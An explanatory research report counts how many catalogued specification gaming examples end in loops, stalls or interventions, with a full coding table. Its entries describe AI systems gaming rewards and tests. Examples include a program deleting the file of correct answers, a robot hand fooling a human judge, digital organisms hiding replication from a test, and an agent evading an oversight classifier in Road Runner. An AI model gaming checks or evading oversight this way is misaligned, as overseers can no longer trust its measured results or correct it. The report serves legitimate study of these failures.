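# Looping and Stalling Among Catalogued Specification Gaming Examples

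## What are catalogues of specification gaming, and why count the loops in them?

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of an AI system without achieving the outcome its designers intended. A much-cited case comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, describes a learning program that earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Instead of finishing the race, the program went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

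Researchers have gathered such cases into public catalogues. Some of the exploits settle into a cycle, as in the boat race, or a standstill, while others change the opponent, the test or the surroundings. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the best-known catalogue, includes a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing and a program-repair system that deleted the file of correct answers a test used to check its output. The proportion that loop or stall matters to an argument about what a more capable reward-seeking system would do.

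### Reward, proxy and wireheading

Most of the systems in the catalogues learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that learns) acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* describes the aim as learning which action to take in each state of the environment to maximise long-term reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule that maps states to actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one race or one attempt to lift a block. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up, typically the sum of the rewards over an episode.

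An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidate solutions with small random changes, then breeds further from those that score best on a fitness function, a formula for how good a candidate is. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before it falls. Fitness plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning.

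Both are usually proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something the designer wants but cannot easily write down. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* says that reward functions are often imperfect proxies for the reward that an expert human would assign. Designers also have a practical reason to reward more than the goal itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) explains that a sparse reward, given only at the goal, often leaves the agent with too little to learn from. Designers therefore add shaped rewards, which increase as the agent gets closer, but an agent can collect these without ever reaching the goal.

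For example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. The reward program worked as written, but it didn't require the arm to stack the blocks.

In wireheading, by contrast, the agent takes control of the signal that rewards it instead of earning the reward as intended. Krakovna and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which a very advanced system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The reward then no longer depends on whether the block is flipped or stacked. They call this reward tampering and treat it as one of the challenges within specification gaming, so wireheading and specification gaming overlap in practice.

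Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is a borderline case. It invented rules of thumb and kept a worth score for each. In *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong retells how one rule looked up the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator, so that its own score kept rising. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, classes this as wireheading in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, while Krakovna's catalogue lists it among its other entries.

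### The earlier lists

Armstrong's post is among the earliest of the lists. He offered half a dozen cases "to motivate thought" about how AI systems could misbehave, and he set no rule for which cases to include. One concerned the computer game Elite Dangerous, in which computer-controlled ships appeared with devastating weapons that nobody had designed. A commenter traced the story to a programmer's explanation of a networking fault and concluded that no learning had taken place. Krakovna's catalogue nonetheless lists the case as "Superweapons" and credits Armstrong.

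Gwern's list began as an appendix to an essay about a popular story, in which a neural network seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. He concludes that this probably never happened, and he urges people to warn with true examples, preferably ones in which the goal itself was wrong. He then lists the examples he has found or can recall. This standard is broad, so the list includes diets that a mathematical optimiser chose to minimise cost without considering taste, and dolphins that made litter because their trainers rewarded them for collecting it.

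Irpan, who worked in robotics, published his essay on 14 February 2018 to explain why reinforcement learning so often fails in practice. Reward hacks are one of several kinds of failure it covers. He took most of his cases from papers, but three came from conversations with colleagues. In one of these, an agent that was supposed to navigate a room learned to walk out of bounds immediately, because ending the episode with zero reward scored higher than staying and collecting penalties. Irpan says he heard these three stories second-hand and has seen no video of them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces all three with his caveat, but none of them is in the public copy of Krakovna's catalogue.

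Catherine Olsson's collection is the hardest to assess because there is no public record of which examples she included or rejected. Simonite (2018), reporting for *Wired*, described her as a Google researcher who had contributed to Krakovna's list and kept a "private zoo of AI bugs."

Lehman and colleagues went about it more systematically. They sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers who work on digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2018 and as a journal article in 2020. The people behind each chosen anecdote became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. This is a much better pedigree than a forum post has. But the organisers were looking for surprise, which is wider than gaming. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups:

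- misspecified fitness functions, where evolution maximised a measure that failed to capture the researcher's aim;
- unintended debugging, where it exploited faults in software or hardware;
- results that went beyond what the experimenters had expected;
- convergence with solutions found in nature.

Only the first two are specification gaming by definition. The organisers call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, which fairly describes how they made it.

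### The master list

Krakovna (2018) announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April that she had merged the scattered lists into one spreadsheet, the master list, which began with 30 examples. Anyone can propose more through a public form, and Krakovna decides which ones fit. In the same post, she acknowledges that the category is "somewhat vague" and limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

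Two of Irpan's failed training runs help show where that line falls. In one, a simulated two-legged runner learned to push itself along on its back. In the other, a robot arm that should have reached for a target learned to spin at full speed. Irpan attributes both to poor exploration, in which the agent settled early on a mediocre habit and never found the better one. Neither agent had found a way to score higher than the intended solution, so Krakovna's rule excludes both, even though the spinning arm repeats itself just as the boat does.

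The spreadsheet has eight columns: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to that source, a credit for whoever passed the case on, and a link for the credit. Krakovna's test concerns the behaviour and sets no standard for the source, so the sources range from journal articles to a GitHub issue, a comment on the forum Hacker News, and a tweet by someone whose robot vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the rear.

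Krakovna and colleagues report that the list had grown to around 60 examples by April 2020, combining existing lists with contributions from the AI community. The public copy has 62 entries, the newest from a 2021 paper. People still use the list, and a page that tracks links to Krakovna's announcement shows new ones as late as July 2026. Others have compiled similar collections, most recently *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

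### How much the lists share

The five or six catalogues are closer to one body of evidence, copied several times, than to separate bodies of evidence. Krakovna thanked Gwern, Olsson and Irpan when she launched the master list. Gwern pointed his readers to Lehman and colleagues as the only comprehensive collection he knew of. Armstrong's follow-up, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, summarised Lehman and colleagues and referred readers to Krakovna.

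The public copy credits 28 of its 62 entries to the other lists: 14 to Lehman and colleagues, ten to Gwern, and two each to Irpan and Armstrong. Olsson shares the credit for two of these. Four of Gwern's ten concern papers from 2019, so the master list was still drawing on his list after its launch.

The overlap is also larger than the credits show. At least ten more entries, including the boat race and the Tetris pause, are in Gwern's list, regardless of which list had them first. This brings the total found in other catalogues to at least 38 of the 62 entries.

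The entries in the master list are also not independent of each other. Three describe PlayFun, a program by Tom Murphy that plays Nintendo games. Another three come from one 1994 paper by Karl Sims on simulated creatures, and three more from one 2018 paper on learning rewards from human preferences. Some entries also share a contributor. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, supplied five.

For a count of loops this has a practical consequence. Armstrong's list, Gwern's list and the master list all include:

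- the Tetris pause;
- a simulated bicycle that circled near its starting point because it gained reward for approaching the goal and lost none for riding away;
- a soccer robot that stood vibrating against the ball because each touch paid.

Pooling the three lists would count each of these cases three times, making repetition and inactivity look more common than they do in any single list. It is better to use one list and count each entry once.

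Copying loses cases too. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg, the program-repair system mentioned earlier, was once given a limit on processor use and produced programs that slept forever. They also describe simulated creatures, bred to jump, that scored well by being tall, motionless towers. Both exploits scored by doing nothing, and neither has an entry in the public copy, although other exploits from the same projects do. Even a careful count of the master list therefore depends on which parts of an anecdote someone thought worth listing.

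### Why the share matters

Some people expect that an agent driven by reward would go idle once it found an easy, steady source, so a wireheading agent would be fairly harmless. The boat and the paused Tetris game fit that view. A commenter under Armstrong's post tells a similar story, without giving a source, in which Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and find in the morning that it had shut itself off, having concluded that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong. Others expect such an agent to keep acting on the world, and some catalogued cases, such as the deleted answer file, fit their view. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the same circling boat and argues that exploits have since progressed to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks. If nearly all catalogued exploits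 ended in loops and stalls, or hardly any did, the count would at least show that one side's examples are not typical.

A count of these examples shows only what is typical of the catalogue. The compilers built these lists to illustrate a problem. Krakovna and colleagues use theirs to show how large the problem is and in how many ways an agent can game an objective, and a varied collection of striking cases suits that purpose. It is less useful for estimating how often anything happens, because the spreadsheet doesn't record how many training runs produced the exploit or how many did not. The settings are also narrow. In *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*, rosehadshar (2023) praised the existing collections but observed that almost all their examples came from demonstrations and toy environments.

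Even the people closest to the cases give only impressions of frequency, without counts, and these impressions are hard to compare. Irpan calls reward hacking "the exception" and says that agents stuck on mediocre solutions are much more common. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises them. Both could be right, since Irpan is considering everything that goes wrong in training and Lehman and colleagues only what surprises people.

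Measuring a rate requires a known set of trials. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested language models on 13 types of exploit that they had not seen in training. After fine-tuning on other exploits, two models each found about 35% of these when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, one model still exploited in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. The master list has no such set of trials, because nobody has kept a record of every experiment in which somebody could have noticed and reported a hack.

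## What counts as a loop, a stall or an intervention?

The master list has no column for how an exploit ended. Other collections don't sort cases by ending either, because they sort them by cause, as Lehman and colleagues did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups 26 newer anecdotes into five "somewhat overlapping" categories, such as gaming a training signal and breaking an intended constraint. An agent that games a training signal can circle endlessly, stand still or make a single clever move, so counting loops requires rules about the behaviour itself.

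### The coding rules

A coder takes one entry at a time, works down these rules and stops at the first that fits.

1. If the exploit works by changing something the task treats as fixed, such as the opponent's software, the score record, the test data or the scene, it is an intervention.
2. If it scores by pausing, passing, withholding output or otherwise not acting, it is a stall.
3. If it settles into a repeated cycle that keeps paying reward without progress on the intended task, it is a loop.
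4. If it scores by any other unintended route, it is a shortcut.

Whether a behavior counts as an intervention depends on what the task gave the agent to work with. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public copy of the master list, includes a robot arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table and moved the table instead. This is an intervention because the table was part of the scene.

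Exploiting a fault in a system is different from changing the system. Lehman and colleagues recount how Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The winning programs created forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. This left the simulator unchanged, so the case is a shortcut. In a 1997 student competition at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won by requesting moves extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. This case is an intervention because the player won by disabling other software.

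Misleading an evaluator also counts as a shortcut, not as changing the evaluator. In another entry, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that a human judge would think it had grasped the object. Nothing in the set-up changed, although a reader who thinks fooling a judge changes the judge would disagree.

The order of the rules matters when an exploit fits two of them. Interventions come first because an agent can alter its surroundings and then stand still, and a coder who checked for stillness first would miss the alteration. This lowers the number of loops and stalls, so it works slightly against the view that reward-seeking agents tend to go idle. Stalls come before loops, but that order doesn't affect their combined share. For example, a reimplementation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo learned to pass forever, which is both a failure to act and a repetition, so it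 counts as a stall.

There are two counts. The strict count includes only loops and stalls that are clear from the list's own description, so anyone with the spreadsheet can check it. The broad count adds entries where a loop or stall is a reasonable reading, is one of several behaviours, or is clear only from the original paper.

### Stillness and containment

People may call an exploit passive because the agent stops moving or because its effect on the world stops growing. The boat that circles for points keeps moving, but its later laps have no effect on the course beyond that of the first. The paused Tetris game fits both meanings. The tic-tac-toe player changed its opponents drastically with one move and then had nothing left to do, so even an intervention's effect can stop growing.

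A cycle can also use up more and more of a shared resource. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by one of the developers of the program-repair system GenProg, lists some of the stranger programs the system produced. Some allocated memory in an infinite loop until the Linux operating system began killing processes, including GenProg. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned them that they looked like spammers. Weimer doesn't report that these programs scored well, and neither case is in the master list, so they are weak evidence about exploits.

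Escalation, meaning growth in an exploit's reach or use of resources, therefore needs a yes-or-no mark separate from the four categories. A "no" is weak evidence that an exploit would not escalate, because the experiments give it little time to grow. Karl Sims's simulated walking creatures lived for ten simulated seconds, and a match in the hide-and-seek experiment discussed below lasts 240 timesteps before everything resets. An exploit that would have spread over a longer run could look contained in either setting.

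### GenProg's empty list and deleted file

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm whose fitness function counts the tests a program passes, so a weak test can lead to a useless repair. Weimer describes two such failures, giving the test and the resulting "fix" for each, and the master list repeats his wording.

One case came from an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Labs, which gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's version passed by always returning an empty list. Although the program still ran and returned something, this is a stall because it scored by withholding the sorted items, and the description is clear enough to include it in the strict count. Weimer notes that additional tests produced a better repair.

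The other failure involved tests that compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. Weimer summarised GenProg's fix as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing". Deleting the file is an intervention and outputting nothing resembles a stall, so under the order of the rules the entry counts as an intervention. A detail in Lehman and colleagues supports that choice. Once one program had deleted the files, all of its competitors also got perfect scores, even though they were still broken. The missing files produced the score, and outputting nothing would have earned no credit if the files had still been there. The entry therefore stays out of the broad count too.

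The programs that slept forever, which the master list omits, would have been an even clearer stall than the empty list. The limit on processor use, which Weimer says was there to catch infinite loops, had ended up favouring programs that did nothing.

### Organisms that played dead

The "Playing dumb" entry is about digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. The list cites *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke and colleagues, 2001), a *Nature* paper about which organisms win when mutations are frequent. The story itself comes from Charles Ofria, who co-wrote the paper by Lehman and colleagues.

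Ofria wanted to stop mutations from speeding up replication so that he could study robustness to mutation separately. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to halt replication whenever they received them, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

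Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks accelerated replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving copies could then replicate faster half the time. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing organisms that would have outpaced their ancestors.

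No rule fits this entry neatly. The organisms left the test as it was, so they did not intervene. They passed it by not acting, which sounds like a stall, but their evolutionary advantage came from the copying they did elsewhere. The second strategy didn't require them to stop. The entry is a shortcut in the strict count, but it is a stall in the broad count because its description includes the phrase "play dead".

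The case may not show that exploits end in inactivity, because the organisms were still only while the researcher measured them, and their inactivity protected the growth he was trying to prevent. Of the hard cases here, it shows most clearly that a system can be inactive without being contained.

### The pinball table and the Road Runner

Atari's pinball game lets the player nudge the table, and a tilt mechanism is supposed to limit how much. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned this game. They mapped which parts of the screen influenced its decisions and found that it ignored the flippers entirely. The network sent the ball into a scoring switch four times to activate a score multiplier. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch,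 scoring endlessly without causing a tilt.

This is clearly a loop, but it might also be an intervention because the table moved. Unlike in the robot arm entry, nudging was one of the controls the game provided, and the agent stayed below the tilt threshold without altering it. The entry therefore goes into the strict count as a loop. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the behaviour an abuse of that threshold and point out that a real machine would probably tilt after a few strong movements. They object that the simulated table tolerates too much movement, which is a fault in the game that the agent used.

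The Road Runner exploit is a loop, but the entry is harder to code because its description is misleading. According to the list, the agent kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2, which sounds like a single escape from a harder level and therefore a shortcut. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that dying at a precise time makes the agent repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

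Saunders and colleagues tested whether human oversight could prevent such deaths. A person watched the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked fatal moves, and a classifier trained on those decisions then took over. An early version of the classifier stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, the character that chases it, to kill it. The position looked unlike the classifier's training examples, which is presumably why the classifier didn't block the behavior. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The wait in the corner was a step in the cycle rather than a stall, because the points still came from replaying the level.

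Road Runner belongs only in the broad count because readers couldn't identify the repetition from the description alone. It is also a less complete loop than the pinball case, since the agent loses a life with each repeat, which limits how long the cycle can last.

The wording of this entry also shows why a coder should ignore motives. "To avoid losing" suggests an agent that withdraws from the game, but the paper describes one that collects more points. In other descriptions, agents pretend, trick or deliberately die. These verbs make the stories easier to follow, but a coder can't tell from them what the agent went on doing.

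### Repetition that gets somewhere

Repeated movement alone does not make a behaviour a loop, since walking robots also repeat their movements. Sims's swimming creatures exploited the way the simulator approximated motion. When they twitched small body parts rapidly, errors built up in the calculation and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. This is a shortcut rather than a loop, because the repeated twitching made the creatures travel, which was their task. Some simulated soft robots also took a shortcut. They sank slightly into the floor between time steps, and the simulator pushed them back out, so they vibrated their way across the ground.

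The soccer robot's vibration against the ball looks similar, but it got nowhere and kept earning reward, so it is a loop.

Neural networks that had to learn which items were poisonous are another example of harmless repetition. The researchers always alternated food and poison, so the networks evolved to eat every other item without examining any of them. Their output was a perfect cycle, but every answer was correct and earned its own reward. The entry is a shortcut because the networks exploited the order of the data rather than repeatedly returning to the same source of reward.

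### Four behaviours in one row

In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, two teams played in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The list has one row for this experiment, copied from a post by the AI company OpenAI, and it contains four exploits:

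- Seekers stood on a box and "surfed" it to the hiders, because the game let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. This is a shortcut.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. This is also a shortcut.
- Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. This is an intervention, since it took away equipment that the game was supposed to contain.
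- In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly. This is a borderline loop.

The game allowed hiders to move ramps, but its rules did not provide for taking one out of the play area altogether. In one of the ordinary strategies that Baker and colleagues describe, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there, which was good play.

Endless running is borderline for a different reason. The hiders repeated one movement, kept earning reward for staying hidden and took no further part in the game as designed, but they never returned to the same spot to complete a circuit. They did this when nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. The published version subtracts 10 from the reward of any agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square. Baker and colleagues report that in less varied arenas, hiders sometimes learned to run away with boxes as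 movable shields. They present this as a simpler strategy, so nearly the same behaviour can be an exploit in one setting and ordinary play in another.

It is simpler to count each row as one entry, and assign it the first category that any of its behaviours meets, than to split rows by behaviour. The hide-and-seek row then counts as an intervention, and is also included in the broad count of loops because of the endless running. Splitting that row into its four behaviours would raise the total from 62 entries to 65, but the list has no consistent unit. GenProg's two exploits have a row each, while the four from hide-and-seek share one and the organisms' two ways of passing Ofria's test share another. Splitting rows would also give more weight to researchers who itemised their surprises.

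Each row accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the total, so no single decision of this kind changes the share much. Deciding ten doubtful rows the same way would change it by about 16 points.

### What the descriptions leave out

Doubtful rows are common because contributors wrote the descriptions to explain how a loophole made the objective fail. For that purpose, it may seem unimportant whether the agent used the loophole once or a thousand times.

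Several entries describe an exploit without specifying whether the behavior then stopped or continued. In one, a robot that had to push an object onto a marker fooled the classifier that judged success by moving its arm "in a peculiar way", but the entry doesn't specify what the arm did next. In the Atari game Hero, a learned model of human preferences rewarded an agent for shots that barely missed a spider. The agent probably kept missing, since each near miss could earn more reward, but the entry doesn't mention this. The corresponding entry for Pong does mention bouncing the ball back and forth, so a coder can call it a loop with confidence. A robot that should have followed a line learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. It may have moved back and forth over the same stretch for the rest of the run, or it may have just backed away.

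Checking the original source helps with some of these, as it did for Road Runner. It can't help with all of them, because some sources are video captions or tweets hardly longer than the catalogue entries.

The strict count misses loops that nobody wrote down, because it classes an exploit with no stated ending as a shortcut. The broad count includes entries where repetition is plausible but unreported, so some of its exploits probably happened once and stopped. If the coding is otherwise sound, the number of loops and stalls among the 62 entries should lie between the two counts.

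## How many entries in the main catalogue loop or stall?

Eleven of the 62 entries in the public copy (18%) clearly end in a loop or a stall. Adding the borderline cases brings the total to 23 (37%). Ten entries (16%) are interventions, and the other 41 (66%) are shortcuts.

A single coder made this count, so nobody has measured how often a second coder would agree. A search for a published figure to compare it with found work that sorts exploits by cause and work that mentions several loops in passing, but no tally of how the exploits in a catalogue end. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), for example, lists endless running in hide-and-seek, long rallies in Pong and loops in three other Atari games among earlier findings, but does not calculate what proportion of exploits behave this way.

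### The coding, entry by entry

The table uses the titles from *Specification Gaming Examples*. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. "Evolution" covers every system that breeds candidates, including simulated ecosystems with no explicit fitness function. "Other" covers PlayFun, Eurisko, an image-conversion network and the computer-controlled ships in Elite Dangerous. The category column gives the strict coding, and the last column marks the 12 entries that are included as loops or stalls only in the broad count.

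| Entry | System | What it did | Category | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | Evolution | Overflowed the simulator's force calculation | Shortcut | – |
| Bicycle | RL | Circled near the goal | Loop | – |
| Block moving | RL | Moved the table instead of the block | Intervention | – |
| Boat race | RL | Circled, hitting the same targets | Loop | – |
| Ceiling | Evolution | Snapped out of bounds instead of clinging on | Shortcut | – |
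| CycleGAN steganography | Other | Hid information in an intermediate image | Shortcut | – |
| Data order - mushrooms | Evolution | Ate every other item without examining it | Shortcut | – |
| Dying to Teleport | Other | Died in order to reappear elsewhere | Shortcut | – |
| Eurisko - authorship | Other | Took credit for high-value items | Intervention | – |
| Eurisko - fleet | Other | Won with masses of stationary ships | Shortcut | Stall |
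| Evolved creatures - clapping | Evolution | Clapped body parts together for free energy | Shortcut | – |
| Evolved creatures - falling | Evolution | Grew tall and fell over | Shortcut | – |
| Evolved creatures - floor collisions | Evolution | Sank into the floor and rebounded | Shortcut | – |
| Evolved creatures - pole vaulting | Evolution | Flipped over on a long pole | Shortcut | – |
| Evolved creatures - self-intersection | Evolution | Slid along with one leg inside the other | Shortcut | – |
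| Evolved creatures - suffocation | Evolution | Gained energy by suffocating | Shortcut | – |
| Evolved creatures - twitching | Evolution | Twitched to build up simulator errors | Shortcut | – |
| Football | RL | Kicked the ball out to get a clear shot | Shortcut | – |
| Goal classifiers | RL | Fooled a classifier with an odd arm movement | Shortcut | – |
| Go pass | RL | Passed forever | Stall | – |
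| Gripper | Evolution | Forced its disabled gripper open | Intervention | – |
| Half Cheetah spinning | RL | Spun, causing an overflow error | Shortcut | Loop |
| Hide-and-seek | RL | Removed ramps; ran endlessly with a box | Intervention | Loop |
| Impossible superposition | Evolution | Put all the carbon atoms at one point | Shortcut | – |
| Indolent Cannibals | Evolution | Bred young and ate them | Shortcut | Loop |
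| Lego stacking | RL | Flipped the block instead of lifting it | Shortcut | – |
| Line following robot | RL | Reversed along a straight section | Shortcut | Loop |
| Logic gate | Evolution | Relied on a disconnected gate | Shortcut | – |
| Long legs | RL | Grew long legs and fell towards the goal | Shortcut | – |
| Minitaur | Evolution | Wedged the ball in a leg joint | Shortcut | – |
| Model-based planner | RL | Planned through badly modelled areas | Shortcut | – |
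| Montezuma's Revenge - key | RL | Made a key reappear | Shortcut | Loop |
| Montezuma's Revenge - room | RL | Stayed in the treasure room collecting points | Loop | – |
| Oscillator | Evolution | Picked up signals from nearby computers | Shortcut | – |
| Overkill | RL | Killed the first enemy over and over | Loop | – |
| Pancake | RL | Threw the pancake as high as possible | Shortcut | – |
| Pinball nudging | RL | Rolled the ball back and forth over a switch | Loop | – |
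| Player Disappearance | Other | Made an opposing player vanish | Intervention | – |
| Playing dumb | Evolution | Stopped replicating during tests | Shortcut | Stall |
| Program repair - sorting | Evolution | Returned an empty list | Stall | – |
| Program repair - files | Evolution | Deleted the correct answers | Intervention | – |
| Qbert - cliff | Evolution | Lured an enemy off the edge repeatedly | Loop | – |
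| Qbert - million | Evolution | Gained points on a finished level | Shortcut | Loop |
| Reward modeling - Hero | RL | Narrowly missed a spider | Shortcut | Loop |
| Reward modeling - Montezuma | RL | Seemed about to grab a key | Shortcut | Loop |
| Reward modeling - Pong | RL | Bounced the ball back and forth | Loop | – |
| Reward modeling - Private Eye | RL | Seemed about to capture a suspect | Shortcut | Loop |
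| Road Runner | RL | Died to replay level 1 | Shortcut | Loop |
| Robot hand | RL | Moved between the camera and the object | Shortcut | – |
| Roomba | RL | Drove backwards, where it had no sensors | Shortcut | – |
| Running gaits | RL | Hopped and dived instead of running normally | Shortcut | – |
| Soccer | RL | Vibrated against the ball | Loop | – |
| Sonic | RL | Slipped through walls | Shortcut | – |
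| Strategy game beta testing | Evolution | Crashed the game | Intervention | – |
| Superweapons | Other | Merged the properties of different weapons | Intervention | – |
| Tetris pass | Other | Paused the game indefinitely | Stall | – |
| Text generator | RL | Wrote obscene text after a sign error | Shortcut | – |
| Tic-tac-toe memory bomb | Evolution | Made opposing programs crash | Intervention | – |
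| Timing attack | Evolution | Inferred labels from storage location | Shortcut | – |
| Walking up walls | Evolution | Wiggled over walls | Shortcut | – |
| Wall Sensor Stack | RL | Tricked a contact sensor | Shortcut | – |
| World Models | Evolution | Stopped monsters from shooting | Intervention | – |

### The clear loops and stalls

Loops outnumber stalls by eight to three, so most of the clear cases involve an agent that stays busy without getting anywhere. Agents that stop acting are rare, at 5% of the catalogue's entries. Video games and board games account for eight of the 11 cases. The boat race is the best known. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the boat repeatedly set itself on fire as it looped.

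In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, each level ends in a treasure room. The game normally moves the player on after a while, but an algorithm called Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that kept the player there indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each kept appearing. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), the highest-scoring route used this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level. The researchers removed these routes before the next stage of training because the bug inflated the scores.

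In another Atari game, Q\*bert, the player hops around a set of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, describe an evolved agent that gathered some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could start the loop again. Lehman and colleagues also describe a loop, but in their version the game never counted the jump as a lost life, and the agent could continue until the experiment's limit of 100,000 frames.

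The Pong entry comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The agent's reward came from a predictor, a neural network trained on choices between pairs of short clips of play. When the researchers gathered all the choices at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the real goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

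Overkill is clearly a loop, but it may not belong in the list. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents on 61 Atari games and found five in which the agent settled into a cycle that kept giving a small reward. In Bank Heist, for instance, bonuses reappeared whenever the agent changed level, so it collected the same one until time ran out. Overkill, the only one of the five in the master list, comes from Elevator Action, where the agent stays on the first floor and keeps killing the first enemy. Toromanoff and colleagues describe all five as loops on a "sub-optimal policy", because the agents found an easy source of reward early and never reached a good score. Krakovna's rule excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal, so a stricter compiler might have rejected this entry.

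The three stalls are the Go program that passed forever, the paused Tetris game and GenProg's empty list.

### The borderline cases

Three of the 12 borderline entries come from one experiment and need the same coding. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) froze reward models from successful runs so that they could no longer learn, then used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real game score fell. The frozen models rewarded moves that looked like the start of a success. These included the near misses in Hero, a move towards a key that the agent never picked up, and an action that seemed to lead to a suspect's capture.

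Repetition is likely in all three games, but none of the descriptions mentions it, so the entries are borderline loops. If videos of the agents showed repetition in all three, the strict count would rise from 11 to 14 entries, or 23%.

The second Q\*bert exploit is borderline because it has no obvious cycle. After finishing the first level, the agent jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not advance. Lehman and colleagues think the agent could have gone on scoring indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and their agent could not trigger it reliably. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs.

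The entry about the key in Montezuma's Revenge describes an agent that makes a key reappear, which may be an intended feature of the game, according to a note in the list. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how a returning key can allow an endless loop. The key in the first room comes back after a delay. If an agent carrying it touches a particular platform in another room, a bug uses up the key and gives a reward, so the agent can fetch the key again and repeat the process. This makes a loop plausible in the older case but doesn't confirm it, because the two agents are different.

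The remaining cases are weaker:

- "Half Cheetah spinning" is about a simulated runner whose reward was its forward speed. The title is the only part of the entry that mentions spinning, while the description reports an overflow error.
- In "Indolent Cannibals", giving birth cost a simulated species no energy. It took up a sedentary life of mating and eating its young, which is a cycle, although the simulation had no task beyond survival for the species to neglect.
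- Eurisko won a naval strategy competition two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by spending its budget on a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. The ships did nothing, but the fleet won, which was the aim of the contest.

The rest of the 12 are Road Runner, hide-and-seek, the line-following robot and the organisms that played dead. Counting every borderline case gives 18 loops and five stalls, so the agent stops acting in at most 8% of entries.

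### The interventions

Six of the ten interventions are already familiar: the robot arm that moved the table, the rule in Eurisko that claimed credit for other rules' work, the hiders that removed ramps, the program that deleted the answer file, the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents, and the superweapons in Elite Dangerous.

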